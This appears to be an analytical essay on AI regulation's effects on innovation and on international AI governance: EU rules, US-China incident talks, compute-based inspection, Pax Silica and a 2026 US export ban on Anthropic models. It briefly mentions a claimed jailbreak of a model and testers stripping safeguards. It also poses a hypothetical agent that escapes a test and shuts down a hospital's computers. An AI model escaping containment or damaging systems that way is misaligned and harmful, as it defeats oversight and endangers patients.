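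Some lessons from GDPR probably carry over to AI rules. Investors disliked not knowing how regulators would enforce GDPR, and frontier developers face similar uncertainty about whether the AI Act covers internal models. GDPR's effects also eased with time for American investors, so a study of an AI law's first six months could make the law look worse than it is. But we can't learn much from a privacy law about the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, which is the main reason for frontier rules.

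### Thresholds and factories

Labour law gives cleaner evidence on how rules affect innovation, because some duties begin at an exact company size. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that companies just below this threshold were unusually unlikely to innovate. They also found that growth in a company's export markets, which normally leads to more innovation, had a much weaker effect on these companies.

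"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimated that French labor rules for companies with at least 50 employees had the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. But the loss was limited to incremental patents, seemingly because companies that were going to cross the 50-employee threshold preferred to do so with a major innovation.

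AI laws have thresholds too. A developer with $490 million in revenue has a reason to stay below California's $500 million threshold, and one planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could trim it slightly to avoid the European duties. The incentive is weak if crossing the threshold makes a much better product, which may be why thresholds seem less of a problem for frontier models than for French workshops. Researchers could check whether developers are avoiding the thresholds by looking for a cluster of models just below each one.

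A more hopeful theory comes from environmental policy. In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, argued that strict but well-designed pollution rules could make companies more competitive, because they would find wasteful practices they had overlooked. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, separated three versions of his idea:

- The weak version is that good rules lead to some innovation.
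- The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a tax on pollution, do this better than rules that prescribe a technology.
- The strong version is that the innovation often more than pays for the cost of complying.

The weak version has fairly good support. Ambec and colleagues described an American study in which a 1% rise in pollution control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but which found no significant link with the total number of patents. Several other studies found more environmental patents. This pattern fits better with rules redirecting innovation than with rules increasing it overall. Another study found that American paper mills under strict rules shifted investment from productivity to pollution control.

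Support for the strong version is much weaker. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of single companies or industries, perhaps because some companies gain from rules that hurt others.

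The narrow version is difficult to apply to AI because regulators have no unit of AI risk comparable to a tonne of sulphur dioxide. A government can tax sulphur dioxide emissions and let each factory decide how to reduce them. Without a reliable measure of risk, an AI regulator tends to prescribe procedures instead, such as a particular kind of test or report. Better measurement by the institutes could help innovation as well as safety by allowing rules that specify a result and let developers choose the method.

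### Studies of AI rules themselves

There is still little direct evidence on how AI rules affect innovation. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. European patenting in the relevant area did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three.

| Patents | Growth in the EU | Growth in the US |
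|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Privacy technology, "high-quality" patents only | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green technology, after the Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% |
| Core AI, around the AI Act proposal | 97.9% | 78.6% |

The AI result provides almost no evidence about the AI Act's effects. It compares the average for 2016–20 with 2021 alone, when the Commission had only proposed the law. Companies had no duties under it until 2025. A second method compared the European Union with a weighted mix of other countries and also found no significant effect. Many advances in AI are also never patented, because developers keep them secret or publish them.

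The privacy result is more informative but depends on what counts as high quality. Tomić and Dragičević counted patents as high quality if they had applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which may measure international teamwork as much as quality. They also noted that the Green Deal and the AI Act came with large public investments, so the money may explain the patents rather than the rules.

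They also found that regulation explained only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explained far more. But the index they used covers general regulation of product markets, not AI or privacy law, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from digital rules.

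*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study the International Monetary Fund published in August, looked at share prices when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Shares in companies that had a large European presence and were quickly hiring AI staff did better than others. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or earlier experience of compliance, and company size didn't explain it. Investors apparently thought knowing how to deal with European regulators would be an advantage.

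Higher share prices are good for those companies, but they aren't evidence of more innovation. Shares can rise because investors expect better products or because they expect fewer competitors. Critics of the law fear that it will reduce competition.

### Vance, Draghi and Bradford

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) reports that Vance called the European Union "late to the race" because of its digital rules and urged it to follow the American free-market approach. He didn't dismiss every safety concern, but he warned that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The fixed-cost example shows how such rules could protect them, though this objection is weaker when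 the rules apply only to the largest developers.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made a more detailed case in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to Tomić and Dragičević, Draghi argued that regulation was one of the main causes of Europe's lag because compliance moves money from research to documentation. He also called for much more investment and better-connected capital markets, so citing the report only as an attack on regulation omits much of its argument. In 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer, and the European Union has since postponed them.

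Technology companies have made similar complaints. Tomić and Dragičević mention Elon Musk, who blamed GDPR for limits on how X could use Europeans' data to train AI, and Meta and Apple, which linked their decisions about releasing AI models and features in Europe to the rules there. Europeans are worse off when a company withholds a product. But the company may also be trying to pressure legislators, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was necessary.

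In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) reported that European companies had less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American companies. Bradford attributed this gap mainly to four causes other than regulation: a fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and the lack of an immigration policy that attracts foreign talent.

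Timing gives this argument some support. Amazon, Google and Facebook were already very large long before GDPR, so that law can't explain why they grew up in the United States. But regulation can still burden companies even if it isn't the main cause of the gap. If Europe fixed its capital markets, the startup in the fixed-cost example could raise €150,000 more easily, but it would still have to spend that money on compliance.

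Draghi and Bradford both consider Europe's divided markets a serious handicap, though their supporters don't usually admit how much the two agree. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2026) likewise lists regulation, fragmented services, scarce finance and rigid labour markets as handicaps. A single strict rule for all 27 EU countries could therefore be better for innovation than 27 milder ones, if national regulators interpret it the same way.

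## Should democracies write the rules without China, and can they do so without the United States?

Democracies can write useful rules for the AI products sold in their own markets without China, and to some extent without the United States. But the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, so rules about how companies build the most dangerous models won't achieve much unless those two governments cooperate. Neither government has signed the newest declarations. Middle powers, states such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan that have influence and some AI capacity but don't host the leading developers, must therefore bargain for what they can get.

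### The case for a like-minded group

Countries with similar views on rights can agree on more than testing methods. China's 2023 rules require generative AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so a joint test for harmful answers could end up treating criticism of the Communist Party as a harm. This is a good reason to keep China out of rules about speech, but a poor one for keeping it out of tests for whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, since the Chinese government also wants to prevent that kind of help. The existing groups aren't very strict about rights, since Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration.

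Allies can also exchange findings that they wouldn't show a rival. If British testers found a way to strip a model of its safeguards, telling Beijing how would be reckless. But some knowledge makes everyone safer when a rival has it. In the 1960s, American officials described in general terms the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly because they wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. Sharing a method for stopping AI agents from escaping their test computers might also make everyone safer.

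Small groups should agree faster. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text and one refusal blocked it, ten governments would all accept about 60% of the time, and a hundred about 0.6%. In practice, diplomats weaken a text until nobody objects, so a large group often produces a weaker text rather than a slower agreement. A small group can still produce a weak text, as the nine governments in Paris did.

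The best argument that democracies can write the rules without the United States is the size of their markets. The European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada together produce a little over a quarter of the world's output, about as much as the United States. Few developers would give up that many customers to avoid a safety test. But this only works on companies that want to sell there, and a model can spread without being sold.

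### What leaving China out costs

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and people can download them even in countries whose rules the models break. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Anthropic's Fable 5 and would probably match its abilities within months.

Suppose a Chinese open-weight model matches an American model's hacking skill after six months. Safeguards on the American model then delay attackers by at most six months, because they can switch to the Chinese one. Hospitals and banks can use that time to fix their systems, and a group of democracies can help them. The democracies' safety institutes can also test the Chinese model, but only after its release, when it is too late to withdraw it.

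A group without China also can't check the largest risks. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model, an agreement among democracies would give nobody the right to inspect the company or demand a warning. This objection is serious, but it also applies to the United States, which is no more bound by the Paris Declaration than China is.

A narrow agreement may be possible. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. It notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, while Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. Similar documents make it easier to agree on what inspectors should look for, though they don't prove that governments would accept inspections.

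Critics also worry that separate groups will harden into blocs. China's foreign ministry has complained about "closed, exclusive small circles" in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

A group can avoid this if outsiders know how to join. In 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, and in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and every UN member now belongs.

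An AI group could likewise admit any state that lets outside evaluators test its developers' models and reports serious incidents. The ozone problem was easier, because companies found substitutes for most of the chemicals and no government expected the chemicals to give it a decisive military advantage.

### Countries that receive the rules

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven.

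Suppose a company in Dakar wants to sell hiring software in Europe. It must meet standards that no Senegalese official helped write, and may have to pass a test with no questions in Wolof. If good software fails because the test handles Wolof names badly, the company has nobody at home to complain to.

Inviting more countries to summits hasn't solved this. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a shift in the official programmes from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. People who work on safety and ethics increasingly meet at side events, so a newly invited country may find that the discussion it wanted to join is no longer part of the main programme.

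Defenders of small groups reply that outsiders still benefit from safer products and can ignore any promise they didn't sign. Outsiders often do benefit, but exporters to Europe can't ignore European law. A stronger reply is that giving every state an equal vote could weaken protection for rights, because autocracies slightly outnumber democracies by V-Dem's count.

Outsiders could have a say in testing without having a veto over rights. They could help choose which languages and local risks to test, run some tests themselves, and receive warnings relevant to them. Kenya's role in the Network's exercises is only a start, since it wrote tasks but has no documented model runs.

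### What the United Nations can add

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review evidence about non-military AI and report each year without telling governments which policies to adopt. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is where governments and others discuss what to do.

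The panel could make the institutes' findings useful to countries that have no institute. A health ministry in Bolivia can't easily tell whether a British test result matters for its hospitals, and may not want to rely on an American company's opinion. The panel could explain the result and point out where experts disagree. But it has no right to test unreleased models, so it needs institutes and developers to share evidence.

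The United States has opposed this work. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, was written just before the Geneva meeting. It argued that AI risks require a minimum of global governance, but that this was a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies. It suggested using the Dialogue to build cooperation among regions and middle powers anyway.

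### China's proposals and the Beijing reports

China favours a system centred on the UN and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes the fullest case for the UN system. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing.

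They argued that no country can contain AI risks alone, and that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading while making cooperation harder. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second suits China, the main target of American chip controls. Even if the controls haven't stopped China, they may have slowed it down.

The next report in the series, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), was more practical. It assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier risks. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep secret.

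Qiao and colleagues recommended joint action in five areas:

- comparable safety evaluations;
- checks on whether developers keep their commitments;
- incident reporting and joint responses;
- rules for agents and open-weight models;
- help for countries with little testing capacity.

Much of this list would fit easily into the Network's work. The contributors came from both China and democratic countries, and included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. The report says it doesn't represent any country's position, so it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

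The Beijing institute and the Network could start by running the same published hacking tasks on a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and comparing their logs. Neither side would need to share secrets such as an unreleased model. If the scores differed, they would learn why, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in the Network's pilot.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

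The United States rejects global AI rules but is willing to talk to China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

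The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi Jinping said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported no result from the dialogue. The relationship is also fragile. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips.

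An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down computers at a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. A message within hours, with the agent's logs attached, could persuade them that it was an accident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would be far too slow in a crisis.

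The institutes could make such messages more credible by agreeing on a log format and a scale for incident severity, since a message is only a denial unless it comes with evidence the other side can check.

Middle powers would benefit if the two strongest AI powers avoided a crisis, but middle powers are not included in these talks. The United States and China might agree to warn each other about rogue agents without agreeing to warn other countries, such as Canada. Brookings, which runs a long-standing unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the world needs both bilateral and global cooperation. Unofficial talks let experts try out ideas before their governments are ready to adopt them.

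### Could AI have a nuclear-style inspectorate?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into other countries, which no AI institute can do. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples and look for signs that some is missing. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. For unused plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month.

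Computing power is the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Suppose that a treaty requires inspection of any training run above 10^26 operations. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its capacity, does 4 × 10^14. The run would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling, they might use 40 megawatts, as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for data centres of that size and check what the chips were doing.

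This would give the institutes the right to see what a developer is training, which they now lack. But the comparison with plutonium has limits, because better chips and methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, and because a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

The nuclear system's exemptions are also a warning. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only at sites they offer. An AI treaty that copied this bargain might require inspections in Canada and Kenya but not in the United States and China, whose developers matter most.

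Rivals have cooperated on nuclear exports, though. The Soviet Union was among the small group of supplier states that began coordinating their controls in 1975. Fear of a shared danger mattered more than ideology. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September want to explore an international institution for AI, but such an institution would need similar support from Washington and Beijing.

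### What the United States refuses and what it signs

Since early 2025, the United States has mostly refused to sign texts that could lead to international limits on its developers, and signed ones that promote or protect American technology.

| Date | Text or body | American position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused to sign |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Voted against its members |
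| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity | Organised and signed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control | Not among the signatories |
| September 2026 | Incident channel with China | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Organised and signed |

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Americans disliked the 2025 Paris statement's focus on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Objections to inclusivity can't fully explain the pattern, because the New Delhi text also dealt with wide access to AI, though it didn't threaten American companies.

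President Trump gave a broader reason in Shenzhen ten days after the Paris Declaration, saying that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The declaration contains no binding rules, but its promises about verification and common standards could become the basis for some.

The United States is still a member of the Network, and membership suits this position because the Network can't regulate anyone. By staying, the United States can influence methods that other governments may later put into law.

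#### Pax Silica

The administration's preferred form of cooperation is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. It began with a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025. By summer 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, presented it as part of a race. He listed three parts of that race (making the best technology, making American-led systems the global default, and securing supply chains), and safety testing was not among them.

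In November 2026 the group produced the San Francisco Declaration. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the first signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. V-Dem classifies four of these ten as autocracies, so the signatories aren't all democracies either.

The United States and its allies agreed to work harder to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage, according to the South Korean report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). The declaration includes plans for five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and the use of AI in important industries. It has no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China. Some EU countries worried that its broad wording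 could reduce their freedom to regulate.

They have some reason to worry, because Pax Silica already covers more than supplies. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* described the group's June statement, which 35 economies signed, as a declaration on regulatory policy. Governments could end up promising light regulation in one group and strict safety standards in another.

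Bean noted other criticisms: the initiative is non-binding, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. It also doesn't replace the institutes' work, because a model trained on chips from a secure supply chain can still break into a hospital's computer systems. But good records of where advanced chips go would help inspectors if governments ever agreed to monitor large training runs.

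### The ban on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, everywhere outside the United States and for every foreigner inside it. According to Axios, an official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and after the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

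| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of talks |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 13 June | Anthropic turns off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Anthropic says selected American companies and agencies may use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
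| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide; Anthropic is still working on wider access to Mythos |

The 18-day ban interrupted work that protected people. Organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own computer systems, according to AAP's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. Some of these organisations provided healthcare, power or water. If defenders have about six months before a similar open-weight model appears, the ban used up about a tenth of that time.

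A government should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, and people who want stricter AI rules can't reasonably object to that. The problem was that the order used nationality as the test. As written, it would have let an American criminal use Fable while blocking a Japanese hospital. It also restricted foreign institutes, whose testers might have helped determine how serious the jailbreak was.

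Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compared the damage from the embargo to that from the 2013 Snowden leaks. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when those leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' data, and many foreign customers began looking for other suppliers. By 2026 some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI capacity, and the embargo gave them another reason to continue. Kerry recommended reviewing leading models through the Network instead of surprising allies.

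A second dispute followed in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic didn't share Mythos 5.1, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies".

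The administration had reversed this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers could again see models before release, but both episodes showed that an agreement with a developer doesn't guarantee access, because the developer's government can override it.

### What do "trusted partners" get?

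The G7's "trusted partners" scheme doesn't seem to have benefited anyone so far. Leaders discussed it at Evian in mid-June as a way around the ban, but no published document appears to set out members, entry conditions or a start date.

Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described a plan to exempt a limited number of partners from the ban. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reported that these could be allied countries or individual companies, and that allies had raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* instead said that Lutnick pitched it. Both accounts could be true, but it matters who proposed the plan, because if allies asked for it, the United States may want something in return.

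President Macron expected progress within weeks. The ban ended less than two weeks later, which removed the scheme's original purpose. Trump's June order on testing uses "trusted partners" differently, to mean the first organisations to receive a model before its general release.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders did endorse something closer to the institutes' work, including sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI. That could support joint testing, but it doesn't guarantee access to a model.

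CEPA warned that such a scheme would turn access into a privilege. A country might hesitate to fine an American company for fear of losing the tools that protect its power grid. Countries outside the scheme would be even worse off. A hospital in Brazil may run the same software as one in France, so if only France had the tools to find the software's flaws, Brazil would be the easier target.

A useful scheme would publish its entry conditions, give notice before cutting anyone off, and let partners' institutes test models before release. It would also share urgent security fixes with everybody, since a fix for common software can protect a Brazilian hospital even if the hospital has no access to the model.

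### What middle powers can bargain with

| Lever | Who has most of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to customers | European Union | A company or the American government can withhold the model |
| Government purchasing | Large public sectors | Governments are a small part of most developers' sales |
| Chip supply | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Using it hurts the supplier too |
| Testing skill | Britain | Testers still need access to the models |

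Access to customers is the strongest lever countries have, particularly if they use it together. Suppose a strict testing condition, including the delay it causes, costs a developer $60 million a year. The developer expects yearly profits of $120 million in Japan, $55 million in Canada, $50 million in South Korea, $40 million in Australia and $10 million in Norway.

If each country demands its own process, the developer will comply only in Japan, leave the other four markets, and earn $60 million. If all five accept one process, plus $5 million of local work in each country, compliance costs $85 million in total. The developer makes $275 million before that cost, so it stays in every market and earns $190 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a shared condition can benefit both sides.

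The June ban showed the limit of this leverage, since a country can't threaten to keep out a model that the United States has already kept out. The United States can also retaliate. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies.

Government purchasing is a weaker but safer tool. A government can use its contracts to require test reports, prompt incident reports and notice before a service ends. A contract can't override an American export order, so essential services also need a second supplier.

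Control over chip supply is more useful for getting a seat in negotiations than for carrying out a threat to cut off that supply. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe wastes some of its bargaining power because it has no cohesive policy on semiconductors. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and stopping sales would cost the company billions.

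Middle powers can also threaten to buy from somebody else. Helberg wants American systems to become the global default, which depends on foreign customers trusting them. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden removal of the best models showed the strategy behind the export programme no longer mattered to decision makers. A government that can switch to a Chinese or European open-weight model is harder to pressure, though it must still check that model for hidden weaknesses and may have to accept lower quality.

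Britain has used its testing skill more successfully than anyone else. Its institute finds flaws that developers want to fix, which gives companies a reason to argue for its access. Nobody has publicly explained why the White House changed its mind in October, and pressure from the companies may have had nothing to do with it, but the institute would have had less support in Washington if it had found nothing useful.

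Other middle powers could build on this by each specializing in one kind of test, such as for attacks on power grids or failures in particular languages. A developer that excluded any of them would then lose useful testing. They could also use these skills on open-weight models, because no American order can cut off their access to those.
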